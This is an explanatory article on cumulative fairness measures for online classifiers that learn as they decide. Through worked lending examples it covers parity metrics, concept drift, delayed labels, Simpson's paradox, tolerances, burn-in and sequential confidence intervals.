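# Cumulative fairness in online classification: tracking long-run discrimination and adjusting decision boundaries

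## Online classifiers, decision boundaries and measures of group fairness

Cumulative fairness is an approach to measuring and limiting discrimination by machine-learning systems that make decisions about people one after another and keep learning as they do. It compares how a system has treated two groups, such as men and women, over all its decisions since it began operating. Researchers have traditionally treated fairness as a static property and checked it once on a fixed set of data, as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). The cumulative notion comes from work on FABBOO, a learning method that Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi describe in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021). They were concerned that gaps too small to matter on any one day can add up.

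### A lender that learns as it lends

Suppose a lender offers small personal loans and applicants arrive one at a time. The lender knows each applicant's income, existing debts and years in their current job. A model turns these features into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores favouring approval. The lender approves everyone whose score is at or above a decision boundary, which is 0.5 unless changed, and refuses everyone else. Approval is the positive decision. Each applicant also has a true label, which is positive for someone who repays and negative for someone who defaults.

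The boundary is separate from the model, so the lender can move it without retraining. Raising it keeps out more defaulters but also turns away more people who would have repaid. The right position depends on the cost of each mistake. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) examines a real case using FICO credit scores, which American lenders use and which run from 300 to 850. A common cutoff for prime-rate loans is 620, where about 18% of people default on some account. If a lender just breaks even at that cutoff, approving a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

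The lender's model is an online classifier because it updates itself as true labels arrive. The usual procedure is test-then-train, also called prequential evaluation. Suppose the current model scores an applicant at 0.57, the lender approves her, and she repays. The model then trains on her features and the label "repaid", and the slightly adjusted model scores the next applicant. Because the model predicts each case before training on it, every case in the stream (the sequence of applicants in order of arrival) provides both a test on unseen data and a training example. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, a 2025 survey, treats this procedure as a standard way to evaluate models on changing data.

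The standard form of test-then-train, which Iosifidis and colleagues use, requires each applicant's true label to arrive before the next applicant does. Lending fits this requirement poorly because labels arrive late. In the FICO data, a default means failing to pay some debt for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for credit labels at 12 to 36 months. Treating unfinished loans as repaid avoids the wait but can make predicted default rates too low. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on mortgage records that counted every loan that had not yet defaulted as repaid. The classifiers underestimated default rates for the six most recent years of lending, with a median error of 59–66%.

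A real lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cano and colleagues note that the classical version of the loan example assumes the lender learns the outcome whatever it decides. The lender here starts out under that assumption and promptly receives a label for every applicant.

### Populations that change and labels that are rare

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between people's features and their true labels. For example, a borrower with a salary in construction may be likely to repay a loan during a boom but much less likely to in the slump that follows. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of features and labels. It distinguishes real drift, the kind just described, from virtual drift,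 in which the mix of applicants changes but the link between features and repayment need not. Drift can be abrupt, gradual (old and new patterns are mixed for a while) or incremental (a single pattern keeps shifting).

Drift is common in credit. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the economy, lending policy and borrowers' behaviour as causes. In the public records of the American platform Lending Club from 2008 to 2018, the default rate varies by year between 13% and 27%. Yin and colleagues report that mortgage default rates changed tenfold during the 2008 housing crisis. They also warn that the effect of late labels can be mistaken for drift, since recent borrowers look safer than earlier ones partly because they have had less time to default.

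Class imbalance means that one label is much rarer than the other. If 950 of every 1,000 applicants repay, a model that approves everyone is right 95% of the time but identifies no one who will default. It also approves men and women at the same rate, so it appears fair. Iosifidis and colleagues found that some earlier methods for fair learning on streams scored well on fairness for a similar reason, because they hardly ever predicted the rare label for anyone. A fairness figure therefore means little without a measure of accuracy on both labels.

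### Three measures of the gap between groups

Suppose the lender has decided on 1,000 applicants, 600 men and 400 women. Women are the protected group, meaning the group the lender wants to protect from discrimination.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repay, approved | 450 | 255 |
| Repay, refused | 50 | 45 |
| Default, approved | 30 | 25 |
| Default, refused | 70 | 75 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

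Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, asks for equal rates of positive decisions in the two groups. The gap is the men's approval rate minus the women's:

P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman) = 480/600 − 280/400 = 0.80 − 0.70 = **0.10**

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, makes the same comparison among those who repay:

P(approved | man, repays) − P(approved | woman, repays) = 450/500 − 255/300 = 0.90 − 0.85 = **0.05**

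Predictive equality turns to the defaulters and compares how often the lender refuses them:

P(refused | man, defaults) − P(refused | woman, defaults) = 70/100 − 75/100 = 0.70 − 0.75 = **−0.05**

All three measures subtract the protected group's rate from the non-protected group's, following Iosifidis and colleagues, and can range from −1 to 1, with 0 as parity. A positive gap in statistical parity or equal opportunity means that women get fewer approvals. Predictive equality compares refusal rates among applicants who would default, so a negative gap goes against women. The lender here refuses 75% of such women and 70% of such men. Some papers, including *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025), use approval rates among these applicants instead, which only reverses the sign.

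Only statistical parity can be computed without true labels. The lender needs just each applicant's sex and its own decision, both of which it has when it makes the decision. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) makes the same point about hiring. The lender can't compute equal opportunity until it knows who repaid, or predictive equality until it knows who defaulted.

Statistical parity is convenient, but Hardt and colleagues object to it on two grounds. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and picking women almost at random, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on women. Second, a perfect classifier violates parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the table, a lender that approved exactly the people who repay would accept 500 of 600 men and 300 of 400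 women, which gives a parity gap of 0.083 even though the lender made no mistakes. The gaps for equal opportunity and predictive equality would both be zero.

However, the labels may themselves reflect discrimination. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (Fish, Kun and Lelkes, 2016) assumes that its training data are biased, so a classifier that reproduces every label perfectly also reproduces the bias. The measure that suits a lender therefore depends largely on how far the lender trusts "repaid" and "defaulted" as a record of what applicants deserved. That trust seems more reasonable for loan repayment than for a manager's past hiring decisions, though a borrower charged a higher rate for no good reason is also more likely to default.

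None of the three measures can settle whether a lender discriminates. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution. The best score profiles people by group in one situation and relies on a directly relevant feature, such as wealth, in the other. Nothing computed from a table like the one above could distinguish the two. Hardt and colleagues therefore present their measure as a way to find problems that need investigation.

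### Where a lender can intervene

A lender can try to reduce the gap in three ways, usually called pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing (Jiang and Dobriban). Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to the records of women who repaid. In-processing changes the training objective, typically by adding a penalty for the gap. Post-processing keeps the trained model and changes its decisions or its boundary.

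Practitioners like post-processing because they can tighten or relax it after deployment without retraining. However, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) note in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that it often loses more accuracy for the same fairness than a method that builds fairness into training.

### Fitting one boundary per group on stored data

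In its standard form, post-processing is a batch procedure. The lender collects past applicants' scores, groups and outcomes, and uses them once to fit a separate boundary for each group. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues compute the share of repayers and the share of defaulters in each group who would get a loan at every possible boundary. They then choose the approval rate for repayers, the same in every group, that gives the lowest total loss, and set each group's boundary to produce that rate. The procedure needs no access to the features or the model's internals.

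A test of this approach used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. A single boundary for everyone yielded 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Boundaries fitted for equal opportunity yielded 92.8%, and those fitted for statistical parity yielded 69.8%. Requiring both equal opportunity and predictive equality, a condition called equalized odds, yielded 80.2% and forced the lender to decide some borderline cases at random.

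Fish and colleagues move the boundary for the protected group only. Their classifiers produce a confidence between −1 and 1, with 0 as the ordinary boundary, and the shifted rule is:

approve if the applicant is in the protected group and confidence ≥ −λ; otherwise apply the ordinary boundary

The procedure picks the shift λ that gives the fewest errors while keeping the statistical parity gap within a chosen limit. The shift should add few errors because a classifier's mistakes tend to cluster near its boundary, so the decisions the shift reverses are the ones most likely to have been wrong. On American census data, where the task was to predict who earns over $50,000, the shift cut the gap of one boosted classifier (a weighted vote of many simple rules) from 0.186 to 0.001 and raised its error from 15.3% to 18.2%.

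To match the men's 80% approval rate, the lender must approve 320 women, 40 more than the present 280. It ranks the 120 refused women from highest score to lowest and uses the fortieth woman's score, say 0.44, as the new boundary for women. This is equivalent to a λ of 0.12 on the scale from −1 to 1. The statistical parity gap is now zero. Suppose 20 of the 40 would repay and 20 would default. The equal opportunity gap then goes from 0.05 to −0.017, since the lender now approves 275 of the 300 women who would repay. The predictive equality gap goes from −0.05 to 0.15, which is wider than any gap in the original table.

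### Why a stream defeats the batch method

Batch fitting requires a stored set of labelled cases, drawn independently from the population the classifier will later face. Iosifidis and colleagues argue that a stream provides neither the stored set nor independent draws from a stable population. A system that processes cases as they arrive typically cannot revisit them, so it has no full list of past scores to rank. They also argue that even with a complete archive, a boundary fitted to the whole history would reflect applicants and conditions that are no longer current, making it harder for the classifier to adapt.

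How quickly a fitted boundary goes stale depends on the measure. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where the share of people with a positive label changes within a group while repayers still look like repayers and defaulters like defaulters. A group's approval rate is then a weighted average:

approval rate = π × (share of repayers approved) + (1 − π) × (share of defaulters approved)

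where π is the fraction of the group that repays. With the new boundary in place, the lender approves 91.7% of women who repay and 45% of women who default. If a downturn hits the sectors where many of the women work and π falls from 0.75 to 0.60, their approval rate drops to 0.60 × 0.917 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.73. The men's stays at 0.80. A gap of 0.07 has reopened although neither the model nor the boundaries have changed, while the gaps in equal opportunity and predictive equality are exactly where they were.

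Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is the normal case. With fixed boundaries, statistical parity holds after such a change only if the classifier is no better than chance in either group or the changes in the two groups cancel. In their simulations, the statistical parity gap grew from near zero to over 0.2 as the shift increased, while the equalized odds gap stayed around 0.03.

A lender who chooses equal opportunity still needs to keep checking its boundaries, because the result holds only for a fixed classifier and one kind of change. Under other forms of drift, the recorded features of repayers change, and so does the share of repayers above any given boundary. An online classifier is also never fixed. Each update changes the scores, usually with accuracy as the only aim, so a boundary of 0.44 chosen for last month's scores may let through a quite different set of women this month.

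## How discrimination accumulates while each window looks fair

Iosifidis and colleagues warn that small gaps accumulate, which can mean four things. The total number of loans women lose to a small bias grows as applications keep coming in. A longer record gives stronger evidence that the bias exists. Combining several windows (stretches of consecutive applications) can produce a gap that is not present in any single window. And a refusal today can hurt the same person's chances next year.

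The cumulative gap, taken over all decisions since the stream began, is good at revealing a small, persistent bias. However, it doesn't grow as the number of lost loans increases, it can mislead when the lender combines windows that differ from each other, and it can't show whether one refusal led to another.

### Lost approvals add up but the gap stays the same

Suppose the lender reviews its decisions in windows of 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women. In every window it approves 30% of the men and 28% of the women, or 150 men and 140 women. Women therefore get 10 fewer approvals per window than they would at the men's rate, and 1,000 fewer after 100 windows. The cumulative gap is then:

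15,000/50,000 − 14,000/50,000 = 0.30 − 0.28 = **0.02**

This is the same gap as in each window, because a rate is an average and averages don't grow with repetition. The number of lost approvals does grow:

shortfall = cumulative gap × women who have applied = 0.02 × 50,000 = **1,000**

If the lender's tolerance (the size of gap that triggers a correction) is 0.05, switching from window gaps to the cumulative gap changes nothing, because neither ever reaches 0.05. To respond to the growing losses, the lender would have to lower its tolerance or track the shortfall itself.

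*Long-term Fairness For Real-time Decision Making* (Du, Muthirayan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about rules that apply separately to each round of decisions. Such a rule might cap the square of the gap at a small number κ. If κ is 0.0004, the gap can be 0.02 in every round, so the sum of the gaps can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For this lender the sum reaches 2 after 100 windows, which, at 500 women per window, is the same 1,000 approvals.

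The total grows because more women are exposed to the bias, not because any woman is treated worse over time. A woman who applies once has the same two-point disadvantage in the hundredth window as in the first. Still, the total measures the harm of leaving a small bias alone, and a large lender harms more women than a small one with the same gap.

### A longer record makes a small bias visible

In any single window the lender's bias is hard to see. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical amount by which chance moves it away from its underlying value, is:

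√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.28 × 0.72/500) ≈ **0.029**

The bias of 0.02 is smaller than the standard error for a single window, which is about 0.03. In about a quarter of windows, women would have an approval rate at least as high as the men's, even though the lender's behaviour never changes. After 100 windows the standard error falls to about 0.003, and the gap is seven standard errors from zero, too large for chance to be a credible explanation. This is the best argument for keeping a cumulative record.

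The improvement is slow, though. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues give a running rate an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) uses this relationship to measure bias, treating a classifier as less biased the more cases it takes to detect a difference between groups. By a common standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 28% takes about 8,000 men and 8,000 women, or 16 windows. If the rates are 30% and 26%, it takes about 2,000 of each, or four windows.

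By the sixteenth window, women have already lost 160 approvals. The wait can be long in practice too. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The test replayed records from Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 in date order, with a limit of 0.1 on differences in error rates between groups. The monitor reached no verdict for an initial two years. The paper describes this as a minor drawback for a tool that stays in use for a long time. That is reasonable over the tool's lifetime, but the delay matters more to the defendants assessed in those two years.

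These calculations assume that the underlying rates are stable, but an online classifier's rates change over time. The cumulative gap is still an exact account of past decisions, but it is a weaker guide to how the classifier behaves now. If the lender removes its bias completely after 50 windows, the cumulative gap at window 100 is still about 0.01, more than three standard errors from zero, which is sound evidence of the earlier discrimination.

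### Chance can make a fair classifier look biased

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a 29% chance of approval, regardless of sex. After one man and one woman have applied, there is a 41% chance that it has approved one and refused the other, making the gap 1 or −1. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) write in *Energy Shields for Fairness* that the short-run record "can be arbitrarily biased even for a fair classifier".

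Their main example is an advertising platform on which two companies bid the same amount. For each visitor, the platform picks one company's advertisement at random with equal probability. Each company should get half the displays, and anything from 40% to 60% is acceptable. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the share is within those limits after a given number of displays:

| Displays so far | Chance that the share is between 40% and 60% |
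|---|---|
| 10 | 66% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

For this reason Cano and colleagues allow a burn-in, a number of early decisions during which the limit doesn't yet apply.

Even windows of 1,000 are fairly noisy for a lender. With 500 men and 500 women in each, about half of the fair lender's windows would show a gap of at least 0.02 in either direction, and about 8 in 100 would show a gap above 0.05. One window therefore isn't enough to tell the fair lender from the biased one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) suggests raising the alarm if a process is biased after 1,000 decisions, because such a process is probably biased at root. That seems reasonable for a gap of 0.15 but would not work for a gap of 0.02.

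Ignoring the sign of the gap makes the problem worse. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that fairness metrics are noisy estimates from finite samples, yet people usually report them as single numbers. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) adds that common summaries of the disparities between groups are biased upwards, so they can show a disparity where a model performs identically for everyone. If the lender averages the size of the gap over many windows without its sign, chance gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel, so the fair lender averages about 0.023 and the biased one about 0.028. With the signs kept, the averages are 0 and 0.02.

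Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If the fair lender tests each of 100 windows at the usual 5% level, it has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing the growing cumulative record after every window is safer but can still mislead, because ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that a monitor that runs continuously instead needs confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often they are checked. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that report after each event how biased a system has been so far. One version has an error bound that holds across all time points together, and another has a weaker bound that holds at each point separately.

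It is often hard to tell how much of an observed gap is due to chance. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) simulated short runs of classifiers on four standard datasets, including credit and bank marketing records, with limits on the gap from 0.05 to 0.20. At the end of the run, the gap exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for statistical parity (after 100 decisions) and 65% for equal opportunity (after 75), even though most of the training methods were designed to produce fair classifiers. These figures reflect both real bias and chance. In a run of 50 men and 50 women, a perfectly fair lender with a 29% approval rate would exceed a limit of 0.1 more than a fifth of the time.

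### Combining windows can create a gap

A gap can also appear in the cumulative record without any bias or bad luck in the windows. The following case is adapted from Cano and colleagues:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Window 2 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Both windows | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | **0.8** |

The lender refuses everyone in window 1 and approves everyone in window 2, so it treats men and women alike in both. But nine of the ten women applied in window 1, and nine of the ten men applied in window 2. Each group's cumulative rate is an average of its window rates, weighted by how many of its members applied in each window, so the women's rate mostly reflects window 1 and the men's mostly reflects window 2. Statisticians call this kind of reversal or distortion Simpson's paradox.

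A milder version could easily happen in lending. Suppose 400 men and 600 women apply in January, when money is tight, and the lender approves 20% of each group. In June the lender has more to lend, 600 men and 400 women apply, and it approves 40% of each group. Over the two months it approves 320 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women. The cumulative gap is 0.04, twice that of the biased lender above, although both monthly gaps are zero.

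The totals alone don't show whether this gap is unfair. If the lender tightened its standards because its funding ran short, the women were unlucky in when they applied. But if it advertised to women only in the months when it had little to lend, it discriminated against them in a way that shows up in the cumulative gap but not in the monthly figures.

Cano and colleagues prove that if every window keeps within a limit and contains equal numbers from the two groups, the combined record keeps within the limit too. For equal opportunity, the numbers of people with positive labels must match. The guarantee also holds if the ratio of men to women is the same in every window, because each window then has the same weight in the men's overall rate as in the women's. Without that condition, even a difference of one person can break the guarantee. Suppose one window has 11 men, 6 of them approved,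 and 10 women, 5 of them approved. The next has 10 men, 5 approved, and 11 women, 5 approved. Each gap is 0.045 and the combined gap is 0.048. Such a small excess hardly matters, and in Cano and colleagues' simulations, limits enforced window by window usually held over the longer record. A large excess requires the mix of applicants and the approval rate to shift together.

The cumulative gap can have the wrong sign when approval rates and the mix of applicants both change over time. Suppose a lender approves 20% of 800 men and 18% of 200 women in January, then 40% of 200 men and 38% of 800 women in June. Women's approval rate is lower by 0.02 in both months. But over the two months the lender approves 240 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, so the cumulative gap is −0.10, in the women's favour. A correction based on that number would make things worse for women. The lender can guard against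 this by also averaging the monthly gaps, weighted by the number of women in each month, which gives 0.02.

### Opposite biases can cancel

Biased windows can also add up to a cumulative record that looks fair. Suppose the lender approves 40% of men and 20% of women in one window, then 20% of men and 40% of women in the next, with 500 applicants of each sex in each window. It has approved 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, so the cumulative gap is zero. But women received 100 fewer approvals in the first window than they would have at the men's rate, and men had the same shortfall in the second.

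The long-run constraint that Du and colleagues propose allows this outcome because it requires only that the signed gaps sum to zero over the whole period. They chose not to require equal rates in every round because, in some rounds, every applicant from one group may fall short of the lender's standard while every applicant from the other meets it. Forcing equal rates in such a round would mean approving unqualified people or refusing qualified ones. This argument works well for small fluctuations in who applies, but it is much weaker for a lender that discriminates against women for half a year and then against men, because the women it refused gain nothing when it later approves different women.

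Long swings can also mislead a statistical monitor. Cano and colleagues describe a process that switches occasionally between two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But a monitor that assumes a single fixed coin, and sees only a long stretch with one of them, will report with high confidence that the process is permanently biased. Window gaps and the cumulative gap measure different things, so a lender that wants to detect both temporary and lasting bias has to track both.

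### One refusal can lead to another

The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a report on research methods from an American scientific advisory body, uses "cumulative discrimination" in a stronger sense. Discrimination is cumulative when an incident affects a person's future outcomes, or those of later generations, as well as the immediate one. The effects can pass from one stage to the next within a field such as employment, from one field to another (a family's housing affects its schools and access to jobs), or from parents to children. They can also reinforce the discrimination that caused them. For instance, people who expect employers to reject them may invest less in training, and their lower skills then strengthen the employers' prejudice.

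The National Research Council cites research showing that a very small bias at each level of an organisation can produce a major one at the top. Suppose employees must pass eight rounds of promotion, and men pass each round 50% of the time and women 48%. Then 0.39% of men and 0.28% of women reach the top, so women's rate is only 72% of men's. The statistical parity gap, which is the difference between the two rates, barely reflects this disparity. It is about 0.001 over all eight rounds, far smaller than the 0.02 at each round.

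The evidence on pay suggests cumulative discrimination but doesn't prove it. Among college-educated Americans, the difference in pay between black and white workers is small when employers first hire them and grows in later years. The National Research Council calls this "at least consistent with" cumulative discrimination but adds that there may be other explanations. Iosifidis and colleagues describe the same pattern and attribute it outright to cumulative discrimination, which is more than the evidence supports.

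Other findings in the report justify the caution. The achievement gap between black and white pupils widens as they move through school, but some research suggests that it widens during the summer, when schools are closed, so discrimination by schools may not be the main cause. Disadvantages can also shrink. One study found that the descendants of American slaves caught up with the descendants of free black Americans in literacy and occupation within two generations of the Civil War. The report calls its own discussion "necessarily quite speculative" because so few studies had tried to measure cumulative effects.

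In the lending example, suppose the lender wrongly refuses a woman in January. Without a loan she can't build up a record of repayment, so when she applies again in June her score is lower and the lender refuses her again. June's refusal may look justified given her features at the time. The cumulative gap counts both refusals but doesn't record that the first helped cause the second. If the first refusal discourages her from ever reapplying, the gap counts only one. Fairness at each round doesn't guarantee long-run fairness here either, because decisions can change the population that applies later, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

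To compute cumulative statistical parity, the lender needs only four running totals: how many applications it has received from men and from women, and how many of each it has approved. Those totals are the same whether two refusals went to one woman or to two. According to the National Research Council, measuring cumulative effects would require a theory of how one incident influences later ones, data that follow the same people over time, and a credible way to identify when discrimination occurred. The lender would have to link each application to the applicant's earlier ones and find out what happened to applicants who never applied again.

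## Tracking the cumulative gap and setting a tolerance

Iosifidis and colleagues define a cumulative version of each fairness measure, built from counts that a lender can update as applicants arrive. For each group, let n be the number of applicants so far and a the number approved. With m for men and w for women:

cumulative statistical parity = a_m/(n_m + l) − a_w/(n_w + l)

The small constant l prevents division by zero at the start of the stream. Cumulative equal opportunity uses the same formula but counts only people who repaid. For cumulative predictive equality, n is the number of defaulters and a is the number of defaulters refused. Retraining the model doesn't change the decisions already counted.

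The lender can compute all three measures from eight counters, four per group, without looking up old applications. Under the starting assumption that it learns every outcome, it counts the applicants in each group who repaid after approval, repaid after refusal, defaulted after approval and defaulted after refusal. If outcomes arrive late, it can keep separate totals of each group's applications and approvals so that statistical parity stays up to date.

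In *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, Zhang and Zhao (2020) give an equivalent definition of cumulative statistical parity based on approvals and refusals, and note that the same formula works on true labels. For the lender, the label version would compare how often men and women repay, which helps show how much of an approval gap was already in the labels.

### What the next decision does

Suppose the lender has now approved 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. Leaving out l, the cumulative gap is:

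300/1,000 − 200/1,000 = 0.30 − 0.20 = **0.10**

The next decision changes only one group's rate:

| Next decision | That group's new rate | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| Man approved | 301/1,001 | 0.1007 |
| Man refused | 300/1,001 | 0.0997 |
| Woman approved | 201/1,001 | 0.0992 |
| Woman refused | 200/1,001 | 0.1002 |

The general rule is:

new rate = old rate + (x − old rate)/n

where x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and n includes the new applicant. Approving a woman has the largest effect here because an approval is furthest from what her group usually gets. Cano and colleagues prove that a running rate can never move by more than 1/n in one step. The cumulative gap therefore becomes harder to shift as the record grows. If only women applied from now on, the lender would have to approve 143 in a row to close the gap.

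The correction term l hardly matters at this size, since the gap is 0.0999 with l = 1. Earlier in the stream, it can create a gap even when the two groups' approval rates are equal, because it lowers the smaller group's rate more. If the lender has approved 27 of 90 men and 3 of 10 women, both rates are 30%, but with l = 1 the formula gives a gap of 0.024 against women.

### Choosing a tolerance

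When the gap exceeds the tolerance, a method such as FABBOO moves the decision boundary. In their experiments, Iosifidis and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.0001, which they describe as no tolerance for discriminatory outcomes. Until a group has about 10,000 members, a single decision can change its rate by more than that. For example, a lender that had approved 30% of 1,000 men and 30% of 1,000 women would exceed the tolerance as soon as it approved one more man or refused one more woman. The COMPAS test dataset has only 5,278 people, so neither group could reach 10,000.

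With a tolerance of 0.0001, the method in practice corrects whenever the protected group is behind at all. That is a reasonable setting, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay below 0.0001. FABBOO's final statistical parity gap averaged 0.0066 over nine datasets, 66 times the tolerance.

Chance matters too. The standard error of the lender's gap is:

√(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80/1,000) ≈ **0.019**

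The gap of 0.10 is about five standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A gap of 0.02 would be much weaker evidence of unfairness, because a fair lender that approved 25% of applicants would show a gap of more than 0.02 in either direction about 30% of the time at this point in the stream. It would show a gap of more than 0.05 only about 1% of the time.

A fixed tolerance of 0.05 permits a shortfall of 50 approvals after 1,000 women have applied and 5,000 after 100,000 have. One solution is to shrink the tolerance as the evidence improves, for example by setting it at three standard errors of the gap. For a lender that approves about 25% of applicants, that is 0.058 with 1,000 people in each group, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.006 with 100,000. The permitted shortfall then grows from 58 approvals to about 580, rather than to 5,000.

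Cano and colleagues' general framework sets a separate target range for every step. In their work on energy shields, the operator chooses one range to tolerate in the short term and a narrower one to reach in the long run. Their tests on credit, income and reoffending data used limits of 0.15 and 0.075.

### Burn-in and smoothing

One reason for a burn-in is that only a few rates are possible after a small number of decisions. Cano and colleagues give the example of a target acceptance rate between 0.6 and 0.7. After four candidates, the rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so no set of decisions can meet the target. Similarly, with five men and five women, the lender's gap can only be a multiple of 0.2, so a tolerance of 0.05 would require a gap of exactly zero.

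The burn-in should also be long enough for a fair lender to have a good chance of passing. If a fair lender approves 25% of applicants, its measured gap has a 95% chance of being within 0.05 after about 1,150 people have applied, split evenly between men and women. If only a tenth of applicants are women, this takes about 3,200 people, because the smaller group contributes most of the noise. A lender should therefore set its burn-in by the size of the smaller group. These figures are for a single check at the end of the burn-in, and staying within the limit at every later step is harder.

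Cano and colleagues say that the choice also involves values, since someone has to decide how much of a system's behaviour to observe before judging it. They imagine a college that waits two years before evaluating a new admissions procedure. The harm falls on people who apply during this burn-in, when no limit protects them.

Smoothing is a more gradual alternative. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* estimates each group's rate as:

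(a + γκ)/(n + κ)

where γ is a prior guess at the rate and κ is the confidence in that guess. This is equivalent to starting the record with κ imaginary applicants, of whom a fraction γ got loans. The correction term l is the special case in which the prior guess is zero, which explains why it can create a false gap. Suppose the lender has approved 4 of its first 10 men and 2 of its first 10 women. The raw gap is 0.20. With γ = 0.25 and κ = 100, the smoothed gap is 0.018. Once 1,000 of each have applied, smoothing changes the gap of 0.10 only slightly, to 0.091.

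In a simulated hiring test with γ = 0.5, κ = 24 and a tolerance of 0.1, the monitor raised no alarms when a company hired 50% of both men and women. When the company hired 50% of men and 20% of women, the monitor raised alarms continuously from about the 85th time point. However, giving both groups the same prior assumes at the outset that there is no gap, so a high κ delays the detection of real discrimination.

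The same paper suggests using simulations to choose κ and the tolerance. It simulated 2,000 rounds of university seminar applications, with 100 applicants per round, under several allocation rules. With a tolerance of 0.1 and κ = 80, random allocation caused 187 times as many alarms as a rule designed to equalise acceptance rates. With κ = 30, it caused about six times as many. The higher κ separates the two rules better, but random allocation isn't biased against anyone, so its alarms are correct only if the aim is equal results rather than finding a biased procedure.

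### Decisions made and underlying rates

Cano and colleagues separate these two aims by modelling each decision as the toss of a coin whose bias may change. Outcome fairness concerns the average result of the tosses, and bias fairness concerns the coin's average bias. A third measure, current fairness, concerns only the coin's latest bias. For the lender, the tosses are its actual approvals and refusals, and the biases are the chances of approval its procedure gave men and women.

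The lender approved 100 fewer women than men out of equal numbers. That count is exact, so it needs no confidence interval and no assumption about how the classifier changed. The lender can only estimate the gap in underlying rates, and the estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.019. A tolerance below the standard error is reasonable if the lender wants to equalise the loans people actually receive, but if it wants to find out whether its classifier is biased, it will mostly be responding to noise with a tolerance that low.

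Without further assumptions, neither gap predicts the future. Cano and colleagues prove this with a process that produces tails until some unknown step and heads afterwards. Before the switch, no monitor can distinguish it from a process that produces tails forever. Similarly, a lender's record can't rule out that the next update to its model will change how the model treats women.

### Intervals for constant checking

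A lender that estimates underlying rates will usually want to check them after every decision, which ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for. The two kinds of monitor that Henzinger and colleagues built differ in what they guarantee:

- **Pointwise sound:** for every n, the probability that the interval at n contains the true value is at least 95%.
- **Uniformly sound:** the probability that the intervals contain the true value at every n is at least 95%.

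*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the uniform version puts "for every n" inside the probability statement. A pointwise monitor may be wrong 5% of the time at each step, and Cano and colleagues note that it will almost surely be wrong at least once over an endless run.

False alarms accumulate slowly because the cumulative record changes little from one check to the next. A fair lender that tests its cumulative record after each of 100 equal windows, using ordinary 95% intervals, has about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 99% if it tests each window separately. But the risk approaches certainty as the checks continue. Under the law of the iterated logarithm, a fair lender's cumulative gap, measured in standard errors, keeps reaching new extremes that grow roughly as √(2 log log n). The ordinary interval stays at 1.96 standard errors, so the gap eventually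 falls outside it.

Uniformly sound intervals avoid this by being wider. For one group's rate, with error probability δ and an underlying rate that doesn't change, Cano and colleagues give these margins:

pointwise: √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

uniform: √(1.1 × (2 log(π log(n)/√6) + log(2/δ))/n)

To get a margin for the gap, the lender can split the 5% risk between the groups and add their margins:

| People in each group | Ordinary 95% interval | Pointwise sound | Uniformly sound |
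|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.038 | ±0.094 | ±0.196 |
| 10,000 | ±0.012 | ±0.030 | ±0.064 |
| 100,000 | ±0.004 | ±0.009 | ±0.021 |

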